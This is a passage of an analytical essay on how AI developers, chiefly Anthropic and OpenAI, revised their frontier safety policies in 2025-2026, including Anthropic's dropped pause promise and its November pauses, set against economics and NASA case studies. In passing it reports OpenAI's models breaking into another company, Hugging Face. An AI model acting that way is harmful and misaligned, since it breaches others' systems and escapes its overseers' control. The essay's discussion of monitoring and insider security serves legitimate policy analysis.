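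The old routine also appears to have outlasted the belief behind it. In August, Anthropic's staff were using the unreleased Model 2 heavily, although the company had not run its full set of pre-release tests on it.

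## The promise to stop until safeguards are ready

OpenAI halted some of its training in the summer of 2026 because its models had broken into another company. Anthropic had once promised to stop before anything went wrong. When it introduced its first policy in 2023, it wrote that the rules implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than it could carry out the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In the second version, from 2024, Anthropic publicly promised not to build or release a model able to cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels" (quoted by GovAI).

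Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. Nine months later it announced that it had paused some of its work anyway.

### Four hopes

Anthropic had hoped that the original policy would reduce risk in four ways. It would pressure the company's staff, because they could not release a model until the safeguards were ready. Rival companies would adopt similar policies. When a model reached a dangerous level, Anthropic would have evidence to show other developers and governments. And by the time the safeguards became too hard for one company to build, governments would see the danger and help.

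In February 2026, Anthropic judged that the pressure on its staff had worked. They had built increasingly accurate filters for questions and answers to meet the company's rule for models that might help beginners make biological or chemical weapons. Others had also followed Anthropic's example. Some rivals had published similar frameworks and built the same kind of filters, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on the idea.

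The hope of shared evidence mostly failed. Anthropic's test results fell in the zone of ambiguity described earlier, so it could not show others that a dangerous moment had arrived. Government help had not come either. Policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and Anthropic saw little progress on safety at the US federal level. It still thought such progress was achievable, but now expected it to take long, deliberate work.

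Pressure and imitation had worked while the safeguards were manageable. Anthropic was counting on shared evidence and government help for when they no longer were. A promise to pause would require a major sacrifice only at that point, so Anthropic's earlier successes are little evidence of whether it would have kept the promise.

Anthropic could also have kept the promise in name by defining the safeguards for its next levels so loosely that it would always meet them. It rejected this option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

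### What version 3.0 put in its place

The new policy starts from a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do, so if a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Anthropic therefore split its old commitments in two. One column of its new table lists what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. Another lists what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks reliably low, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

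The gap between the columns is widest for AI that automates research. Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to argue convincingly that no user or malicious insider would gain significant help toward a catastrophe, even a user backed by a leading state or the company's own chief executive. Anthropic itself planned ambitious security research, centralized records of all its critical development work that AI would search for suspicious behavior, and several other measures. These could all be valuable, but Anthropic could complete them all and still be unable to make that argument.

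Anthropic publishes the plans, with dates, in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on. It describes them as goals rather than hard commitments. It also promises to try not to weaken a goal simply because it failed to reach it, though Anthropic itself judges whether it has kept that promise.

Anthropic kept its existing protections. GovAI noted that the company promised to maintain them regardless of what competitors did, but that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not maintain them. Anthropic changed stronger security against theft by state-backed attackers, which the old policy had listed as a future requirement, into a recommendation to the industry.

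### Karnofsky's defense

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and spent about a year arguing for the change. He thought the old policy had design faults that would do more harm as models improved, and he did not present the change as a sad necessity.

Karnofsky wants safety rules to reduce risk as much as possible relative to the commercial harm they cause. He says he does not value business goals for their own sake. He worries that a burdensome rule with little benefit takes up the time of the people who care most about safety, encourages others to meet its wording while ignoring its purpose, and makes everyone else resent safety work. A rigid commitment helps if the people who wrote it predicted the future well, but otherwise it gets in the way of doing the right thing.

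Karnofsky's best example is security. Anthropic's effort to meet its own standard focused on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems, which would slow a thief copying the very large files that contain a model's weights. Karnofsky considers these limits a reasonable bet but suspects that they drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard was supposed to stop sophisticated employees with access to the weights.

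The old policy did produce results where the goal was achievable. For the biological filters to work, engineers had to build them into the company's products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and outside companies that sold access to Claude had to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes the policy got them to cooperate when they otherwise might not have, although he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

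People generally took the next level of safeguards to require protecting the weights against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought that within two years its models might well reach the abilities that would trigger this requirement. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff could try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the models would not reach the threshold soon. The pressure that had helped with the filters disappeared because nobody could see which work would satisfy the rule.

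The rule also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that its models had crossed a threshold. GovAI explains that declaring a crossing would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so a company under that rule might describe its models as less dangerous than they are.

Karnofsky does not think Anthropic should simply have accepted the pause. He thinks the company would probably spend a long time unable either to show that its models were safe or to convince others that they were dangerous. Stopping alone during that time might look like a false alarm and make a later warning less effective. He can imagine circumstances when stopping alone to raise the alarm would be the best choice, but he does not want the company to commit to it in advance.

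He also objects to treating a safety policy as sacred. If people condemn every relaxation as a broken promise, companies will be afraid to admit mistakes and will write timid policies from the start. He would have pushed for a much less ambitious first policy if he had expected this reaction. He thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making all policies hard to change.

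This fits the research on unlearning fairly well. Starbuck's advice to treat current methods as experiments works only if people can end an experiment without disgrace. But participants also need to know they are part of an experiment, and many people outside Anthropic did not know that the promise was one.

### The people who believed it

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, replied that the impression was no accident. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company, and that he should hold the company to it rather than to the vaguer understanding that Anthropic would avoid speeding up AI progress. He exempts Karnofsky, whose statements to him had been consistent.

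Habryka's main objection is that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can cancel the commitment when the time comes. The old policy listed conditions for a pause, but Anthropic's leaders could rewrite it if they no longer thought pausing was a good idea. He would not have objected in this way if Anthropic had described the policy as an internal plan published for transparency.

Other critics reject the comparison with routine revisions. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to drop the promise to stop if dangerous abilities arrived before safeguards were ready, which they saw as the policy's purpose. Some say people chose careers because of that promise. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom. Asking for such accounts is reasonable, but much of the evidence would be private conversations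 like Habryka's, and someone who took a job partly because of a published policy may not have been promised anything personally.

Critics also complained that Anthropic treated the political climate as something it could not change. They argued that a leading developer can influence politics, and that Anthropic could have announced loudly that competition was forcing it to abandon a protection it believed in. GovAI argues more mildly that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic's own reasoning requires it to push harder for regulation than it was doing in early 2026. One commenter also pointed out that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and that both gain financially when the company does well. That is a good reason to check his arguments carefully, but it does not show which of them are wrong.

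GovAI disliked the revision at first but viewed it more favorably after studying it. It considered three options for Anthropic. The company could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the old policy's exception for competitors, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and disclose more. GovAI preferred the third option, partly because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

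GovAI still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted much more attention than publishing a report that justifies a risky release. It also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new disclosures. It suggested that Anthropic could have promised more on its own without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

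### Rules and discretion

Economists have studied a similar problem. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that even a government with good intentions can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by binding itself to a rule. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams there. But once the houses exist, building the dams is the best thing to do. People foresee this, so they ignore the announcement and build houses anyway.

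Tarn, the imaginary chatbot developer, could face the same difficulty. Suppose releasing a model with working safeguards is worth 100 to everyone concerned, releasing it without them is worth 40, and waiting until they are ready is worth 20. If the safeguards are late, Tarn does better by breaking its promise and releasing the model without them. Its staff can work this out too, and if they expect Tarn to do so, they have less reason to finish the safeguards on time.

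| Safeguards | Chance they are ready if everyone expects Tarn to wait | Chance if everyone expects Tarn to release anyway | Average value with a binding promise | Average value if Tarn decides later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach | 90% | 50% | 92 | 70 |
| Nearly out of reach | 5% | 2% | 24 | 41 |

When the safeguards are within reach, the promise is worth having even though Tarn will sometimes regret it. It raises the average from 70 to 92, because the safeguards are usually ready and Tarn rarely has to wait. When the safeguards are nearly out of reach, even a promise that everyone believes hardly changes how often they are ready, so it mostly makes Tarn wait, and the average falls from 41 to 24. In Karnofsky's account of Anthropic, the biological filters resemble the upper row and protection against state-backed thieves resembles the lower.

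These results depend on valuing an unprotected release at 40, which is what Tarn earns from it. If the public bears a risk that cancels the whole benefit, the release has a total value of zero. Letting Tarn decide later then has an average value of only 2 in the lower row, compared with 24 for the promise, yet Tarn still wants to release. Someone who thinks an unprotected model could cause a catastrophe will therefore want the promise even when the safeguards are out of reach. Karnofsky and his critics seem to disagree about this at least as much as about honesty. Karnofsky also doubts that one company's pause would reduce the danger much while others continue, which would make waiting worth less.

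The calculation also shows why the critics do not have to accuse anyone of bad faith. Kydland and Prescott's government breaks its promise because doing so is the best choice at that moment. Anthropic's leaders could have been sincere in 2023 and still reached a point where breaking their promise was the best choice.

A breakable promise can still hold if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. The economist Susanne Lohmann argued in 1992 that a government should let its central bank follow a strict policy but keep the power to overrule it, with a penalty for doing so, so that it would use that power only in extreme situations. Tarn would keep its promise if the penalty for breaking it were more than 20. No court enforces a voluntary safety policy, so most of the penalty is public anger and lost trust. Karnofsky is asking people to reduce that penalty for revisions that make sense. But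 a penalty small enough to make honest revisions easy may also make convenient ones easy.

Anthropic revised the policy before it had declared any model to have reached the higher levels, which looks better than revising it once a pause was due. But its leaders already expected to reach those levels fairly soon, so they could foresee what they would have to give up to keep the promise.

### When a rival goes ahead without safeguards

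A developer can limit this problem by stating in advance when its promise will lapse. Competitor clauses do this by making safeguards depend on what other companies do. GovAI traces how Anthropic's clause grew from a footnote about emergencies into the principle behind the whole policy.

| Clause | What triggers it | What follows | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions | The case for doing so, as far as possible, after consulting governments |
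| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes, or will soon pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards | The overall level of risk, with a major effort to persuade the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No particular event | Google's use of its measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | Nothing specific to the clause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI rigorously confirms that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its requirements, if this does not meaningfully increase overall risk and it stays more protective than the rival | The change itself, and information showing that OpenAI is still more protective |
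| Anthropic, February 2026 | Other developers follow the industry recommendations, Anthropic has a clear lead, or a rival has a better safeguard at similar cost | Anthropic adopts stronger safeguards, or makes a significant effort to match the better one | Any gap between its safeguards and its recommendations, in its risk reports |

OpenAI's clause is the hardest to use unnoticed because the company needs a confirmed case and has to announce the change. Google's is the easiest because it doesn't specify an event, and Google could rely on it without saying so.

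The clauses also treat uncertainty differently. Suppose Tarn suspects that a rival has weak protection against theft, but can't find out because companies keep their security details secret. Under a clause like OpenAI's, Tarn keeps its own safeguards in place until it has proof. Under Anthropic's new one, Tarn starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them once it is confident that the others have done the same. GovAI points out this change of starting point, which may matter more than the exact conditions because developers will usually know little about their rivals' internal safeguards.

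An advantage of Anthropic's clause is that a rival's good behavior can raise Anthropic's standards. But if every company waits for the others, none will raise its standards. Levinthal and March described the same problem with experiments, which each company would like someone else to pay for. The promise to match a better safeguard avoids some of this problem, because one company's example is enough to trigger it.

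OpenAI's condition about overall risk also has a weakness, because small increases in risk can add up. Suppose one unprotected model creates a 5% chance of a catastrophe, and each additional one adds one percentage point because most attackers already have what they need. The second, third, fourth and fifth companies to relax their safeguards can each argue that they barely add to the risk, but together those four raise it from 5% to 9%. Staying slightly better than the worst developer doesn't prevent this, since the worst developer still determines how far the others may relax their safeguards.

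### What Anthropic paused in November

In June 2026 Anthropic still argued against stopping alone, and called for a pause that several leading developers would agree to and outsiders could verify. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that the company thought a pause by one developer would be easier to arrange but would mostly give the lead to developers that kept going.

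By September, Anthropic's chief executive was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). In October he defended Anthropic's record of giving up commercial advantages for safety. His examples included holding back the model Mythos for four months, according to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*.

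Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. The statement declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab and accused it of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers cited the promise dropped in February. Nolan adds that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months, some of whom argued that it had pushed the whole industry closer to self-improving AI. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters and called for a ban on building such AI.

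On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down in several ways, which news reports partly conflated. For example, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports a six-week delay in a model's public release, but the delay was to the start of training for the next model.

| Measure | What it holds back | When it ends |
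|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | When Anthropic has improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests |
| Internal limit | Full use of one frontier model by Anthropic's own staff | After more testing and stronger monitoring and controls |
| Training delay | Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the next model | In January, after at least six weeks, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied |
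| Waiting period, as an experiment | Use of each model that advances the frontier in research on more capable models | 14 days after the model's training |

Anthropic paused releases, with no fixed end date, after finding that its filters fell below the standard it thought more capable models required. The pause covers only the general release of new frontier models, so it does not affect models already on sale and seems to allow giving new ones to selected customers. Amodei wrote that the pause had begun "recently" and had delayed some launches.

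The training delay was instead meant to give Anthropic time to protect the new model's weights better and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. In that paragraph, Amodei gives no measure of how secure or well aligned the model would have to be.

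Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These moves could matter more than the six-week delay, which helps only if people use it to improve something.

Amodei did not return to the idea of stopping until AI is safe. He still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose the benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. But he had come to think the current period was dangerous enough to require slowing down as well as good technique.

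He also hopes that if one company pauses, others will follow. When people accept jobs at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then often become interested in it. He admits that encouraging imitation works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

His legislative proposals come close to the promise that Anthropic dropped. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he wants to block the training or release of models above certain ability levels unless safety and security improve to match. He prefers this rule to a limit on the computing power companies may use for research, because the rule rewards them for building better safeguards. The main difference from the 2023 policy is that a government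 would apply the rule to everyone. His position on this point has been fairly consistent since February, when Anthropic turned such measures into recommendations for the whole industry.

### How much the delay costs

A pause is stronger evidence of a company's priorities if the company gives something up by pausing. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be about half its lead.

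Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gets a much smaller figure by looking at how long the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. His group, the AI Futures Project, used a computer model to estimate a median of only two or three days, about 5% to 7% of six weeks, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company will know more and have better methods when the delayed training begins.

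The 14-day waiting period is the least noticed of Anthropic's measures, but it may slow the company down the most. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days to begin with, which the group estimates would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. These figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and they assume that the rule would cover every small improvement to a model.

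The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it appears. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that hiding this after such a public announcement would be reckless, since an employee would probably expose it. Outsiders can't tell without Anthropic's training schedule.

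Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors did not seem alarmed. One day's price change is poor evidence of why they rose, especially for a company that had been public for less than two weeks. But if shareholders reward a company for announcing a delay, the announcement is weaker evidence of what the company would sacrifice when caution was unpopular.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term. He doubts that good examples can make up for how fast Anthropic is advancing the field. By racing to build superintelligence while also competing on safety, it encourages other companies to do both, and he considers the safety standard they would copy badly inadequate.

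### What a pause without a promise shows

The old policy was based on the assumptions that a developer should stop if its safeguards were not ready, and that a written promise would make it stop. The November pause has different implications for each assumption.

Anthropic's release pause is close to what the 2023 policy called for. The company judged its filters inadequate for more capable models and held those models back until the filters were good enough. It did this alone, five months after arguing that a pause by one company would mostly give competitors the lead. That argument evidently does not apply to short delays with a clear task to finish, but it may still apply to the case that led Anthropic to drop the promise, where safeguards would take years.

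OpenAI had also halted some of its own training twice since July, so Anthropic risked less by pausing than it would have a year earlier. This is how a competitor clause is supposed to work when it raises standards, although neither company has said that it paused because the other did.

It is harder to say whether the promise was ever needed. Anthropic paused without one, so its leaders' concern, or pressure from critics, may have been enough. But the company was under close scrutiny that November. It had just sold shares to the public, faced an open statement against it, and was about to deal with a Congress whose new majority wanted to regulate AI. A promise is meant for years when nobody is watching closely. The drug companies that became less careful some time after a serious error had also cared about safety just after it happened.

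The threshold for automated research is a better comparison. On November 10, Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold, which began as its working definition of the higher of two levels in the old policy. That policy would have required Anthropic to protect a model at that level against theft by state-backed attackers. Anthropic did not think it could do this alone, so it would have had to stop for much longer than six weeks, use its exception for competitors, or rewrite the rules that month.

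Under the old rule, Anthropic might also have avoided making the declaration. Karnofsky and GovAI had both worried that the rule discouraged frankness, and Anthropic made this declaration when its policy did not require it to stop as a result. Karnofsky's supporters can reasonably count that in favor of the revision. The critics can reply that the company has now announced the situation the promise was written for, and training is due to resume in January.

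Amodei has said that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. An extension would be stronger evidence than the first six weeks, because the company would be accepting an unplanned delay when its rivals' next models were closer to release.

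## Telling a justified revision from a weakened standard

Anthropic's supporters and critics mostly agree about what the company removed from its policy in February 2026, but disagree about whether the removal reflected learning. The same dispute comes up whenever a developer relaxes a rule, because the developer nearly always presents the change as a lesson learned. Sometimes it is, but organizations also lower their standards out of habit, keep policies mainly for show, or lose the people who knew why a rule existed, and an outsider can easily mistake any of these for unlearning.

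### How NASA got used to damaged seals

Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The designers expected hot gas would never reach the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas burned away part of one.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied what NASA did next and found a sequence that repeated for years. Engineers found damage that the design had not predicted and formally recorded it as a risk. Their tests and calculations then suggested that a ring could lose even more material and still seal, and that a second ring would back it up. Managers accepted the risk in writing, and the shuttle flew. When it came back safely, the damage they had accepted became the baseline for judging the next flight.

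In January 1985, after the coldest shuttle launch so far, engineers found that hot gas had blown past a rubber ring that sealed a booster joint. That April, a ring failed to seal and the gas damaged its backup. NASA placed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it for every flight that followed. On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch in the cold weather forecast for the next morning. NASA managers objected that the evidence about cold was inconclusive, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

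Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. "Deviance" here means a departure from what the design predicted, rather than from NASA's rules, which the managers had mostly followed. The process can look like unlearning because NASA did discard a false belief, that the rings were safe from hot gas, on good evidence and with full paperwork. But this discovery should have made NASA doubt that it understood the joint, and instead NASA relaxed the standard.

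Suppose Tarn allows 1% of test attacks to get past its filter. For a new model, the figure is 1.5%. Staff study the successful attacks, decide they yielded little of use, and approve the model. The figure rises by half with each of the next four models, and staff approve those too. By the fifth model it is 7.6% (1.5^5), although no single decision looked reckless. Tarn would notice the drift if it compared each model with the original 1% rather than with the last model it approved.

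### Policies for show

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them. Following these structures closely could be expensive or impossible, so organizations keep them separate from daily work, set vague goals and discourage close inspection, a practice called decoupling. James Westphal and Edward Zajac later found that many American companies that announced plans to buy back their own shares bought few or none.

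A developer could publish a revised framework without changing its tests or approvals. Its practice can also be stricter than its written framework, as OpenAI's safeguards have been since the summer of 2026. The two can even differ by accident, as when Anthropic forgot to protect contractor platforms.

A company that finds its practice falling short of its policy can improve the practice or relax the policy to match. The relaxed policy describes the practice more accurately but requires less of the company. Readers can judge such a revision only if the company admits the gap. Anthropic did so in 2024, when it disclosed that it had not established its sixfold safety margin and removed the margin from its policy.

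### OpenAI's Preparedness team

Staff changes at OpenAI shortly before it announced its 2026 rewrite raised the possibility of organizational forgetting. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported on July 11 that Johannes Heidecke was leaving and that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice president. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

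OpenAI denied this on August 18, the day it announced the rewrite. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Neither OpenAI nor the Financial Times disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI said these leaders all report to its new head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job in the reorganization.

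This doesn't show that OpenAI forgot anything. The specialists presumably still know their subjects. OpenAI is more likely to lose knowledge that spans subjects, such as why a "High" rating in biology should call for as much caution as one in cybersecurity. Constantin similarly argues that no single team now has the whole picture. If the rewritten framework omits an old safeguard and nobody at OpenAI can explain why, forgetting will be a more plausible explanation than it is now.

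### Five questions for a revision

Outsiders can ask five questions about any revision. They matter most when a company relaxes a rule.

1. *Does the company name the belief it is dropping?* If it announces only the new rule, its staff may go on relying on the old belief elsewhere.
2. *Is there evidence that the belief failed, apart from what it cost to act on it?* This could be an incident, a test result or a study. An argument counts for less, especially if the company could have made it years earlier. High cost may be a good reason to change a rule, but it does not make the belief behind the rule false.
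3. *Does the replacement cover the same harm?* If Tarn drops its biology exam because the exam misses dangerous models, it needs another way to find them. NASA stopped expecting undamaged rings and put nothing in place to make the joint safe.
4. *Did the company make the change before the old rule was about to bind?* A company that waits until a rule is about to cost it something has a motive to find fault with the rule.
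5. *Can outsiders check the result?* Being able to read the new wording is not enough. They need some way to find out how well the new rule protects people.

### Eight days in May 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy is hard to judge because the company gave sensible reasons for the change but made it at a suspicious time. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, Anthropic decided to apply its stronger ASL-3 safeguards to its next top model, whether or not the model needed them. On May 14, it narrowed the security half of that standard. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that on May 22 the company announced it was activating ASL-3.

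The standard was supposed to make Anthropic "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its model weights. In the previous version, Anthropic promised to mitigate "most insider risk," but in version 2.2 it promised to mitigate only "basic" insider risk. An insider counts as basic if they cannot get into the systems that process model weights. Anyone who has access to those systems, or can request it for a limited time, counts as sophisticated, however little they know about hacking. If 40 of Tarn's 500 employees could request access, a standard like this would cover the other 460 but not the 40 who would not need to break in.

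Anthropic justified the revision, as described earlier, by saying that it worried more about jailbreaks and sabotage by AI than about theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The company also had protections against the people it had just excluded. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that any employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval for access that expires automatically. Anthropic had also started to limit how fast data could leave its secure systems, and 5.2% of its staff worked in security or related jobs. The revision withdrew Anthropic's promise that these controls would be good enough against an employee with access, but it did not leave the weights open to any employee who wanted them.

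Critics thought that Anthropic had weakened its security standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. One detailed critique also contained three objections to the company's reasoning. First, criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a standard that leaves out employees with access may also give weaker protection against outsiders. Second, technical staff can no longer judge security simply by asking themselves whether they could steal the weights. Third, the standard had to last until Anthropic's models reached the next threshold, by which time they might be able to do the work of a junior AI researcher. A careless or hostile rival would have good reason to steal such a model.

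The same critic suspected that Anthropic had briefly violated its own policy, but also offered innocent explanations. For example, the company might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. The critic credited Anthropic with explaining its changes and considered other developers' security commitments worse.

The five questions give a mixed answer:

- *Naming the belief:* partly. Anthropic wrote that its threat models "do not warrant" protection against these insiders. It did not say whether it had ever thought they did, or had simply written the earlier footnote carelessly.
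- *Evidence:* an argument, but no data. Anthropic didn't publish how many employees the change excluded. It could have made the same argument on March 31, when it published version 2.1 with the old footnote intact.
- *The same harm:* partly. Better filters address the jailbreaks that Anthropic considered the main danger, but no new promise covers theft by an employee with access.
- *Timing:* no. Anthropic had already decided to apply the standard, and changed it eight days before doing so.
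- *Outside checks:* no. Anthropic published a marked-up copy of the wording, but outsiders can't tell whether it met the old standard on May 13, or how many people the new one leaves out.

The timing has a reasonable explanation. People read a standard's footnotes more closely when they have to implement it than when they only have to publish it. Karnofsky recalled that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered employees with access, so Anthropic may have been settling a real ambiguity.

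If so, the new wording did not settle the matter for long. Later in 2025, critics asked whether employees of the cloud companies that run Claude also counted as insiders. One critic thought that Anthropic's reading could exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, and that most readers would have guessed 50 to 100. An Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access, but had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorized to use the weights themselves. Even after asking around, the employee was not sure why the footnote referred to access to *systems*, so within about six months the reason for the wording had become hard to recover even inside the company.

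Anthropic may well have been right that this protection did little to stop beginners from making weapons. But its published reasons do not explain why it had to change the rule that week, and it has not said whether it was meeting the old standard, which would be the most useful fact to know.

### Revisions just before a release

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, and released its o3 model the next day. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones with appropriate safeguards. That description overstates the change, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards.

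OpenAI rated o3 below High in all three areas that the new framework tracked, so the rule about High models would not have blocked its release. That rule became relevant three months later, when OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology. The decision to stop tracking persuasion is harder to judge. OpenAI had rated earlier models for persuasion but apparently published no such rating for o3, so outsiders cannot tell whether the old rule would have affected its release. A revision made just before a release deserves a closer look, but it is suspicious only if the old rule would have affected that release.

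Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy removed a promise to define ASL-4, the next level of danger, by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic activated ASL-3 52 days later. When Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed this out, Anthropic answered that its current policy did define the abilities that would require ASL-4. That was true, but the original promise had also included tests that would warn when a model was getting close to those abilities.

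Anthropic had explained the removal in the policy's changelog. The summary on its web page about policy versions, where more people would look, mentioned the new commitment to reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards changed, but not the commitment it replaced. A spokesperson objected to the suggestion that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, pointing out that the board had to approve changes. Obsolete accepted that a safety plan should change with new information, but wanted companies to distinguish clearly between clarifying a commitment and abandoning it.

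### Eight revisions compared

In the table, "silent" means the published record does not settle the question. "Partly" under evidence means the company gave an argument without much data.

| Revision | Names the belief? | Evidence apart from cost? | Covers the same harm? | Changed before the rule was about to bind? | Outsiders can check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024): arguments replace fixed tests | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
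| Anthropic 2.1 (March 2025): no promise to define the next level's tests early | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| OpenAI version 2 (April 2025): persuasion removed | No | Silent | Partly | Silent | Partly |
| Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025): more insiders excluded | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026): promise to pause removed | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
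| Google 3.1 (April 2026): more protection against insiders | No | Silent | Yes | Raises the standard | No |
| Anthropic 3.3 (May 2026): new weapons threshold | No | Silent | Partly | Silent | Partly |
| OpenAI (August 2026): internal tests monitored | Yes | Yes | Yes | Raises the standard | Partly |

Some of these scores are debatable. Version 2.0 gets a "no" for timing because the old rules already applied and Anthropic had fallen short of some of them, though it disclosed this itself. Version 3.0 gets a "partly" because no model had yet triggered the promise to pause, though Anthropic's leaders expected one to fairly soon. OpenAI's change in August 2026 scores best, but OpenAI made it only after its models had broken into Hugging Face, and it has not yet written the change into its framework.

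Adding up the scores would be misleading. Google's revision would look worse than Anthropic's version 3.0, even though Google strengthened a protection and Anthropic gave up its central promise. Companies score better when they explain themselves, and Anthropic publishes more explanations than Google does. The table also gives equal space to a footnote about employees and a promise to stop building dangerous models. Nor does it show whether a dropped belief was true. A company might have excellent evidence that it cannot publish, or it might have written a persuasive changelog for a decision it made to save money.

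### When a convenient change is also correct

Companies often discover that a rule is wrong when they first have to follow it. Until then the rule doesn't restrict them, so nobody has much reason to examine it. A badly designed rule is also likely to be burdensome for the protection it gives, so the rules companies most want to drop will include many they should drop.

A hypothetical example shows how much the timing of a revision should count against it. Suppose developers have 200 safety rules, 60 outdated and 140 sound. If they review the rules long before any of them bind, they revise half of the outdated ones and wrongly weaken 5% of the sound ones. If they wait until the rules are about to bind, they look harder and revise 90% of the outdated ones, but under pressure they also wrongly weaken 40% of the sound ones.

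| When developers revise | Outdated rules revised | Sound rules weakened | Share of revisions that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
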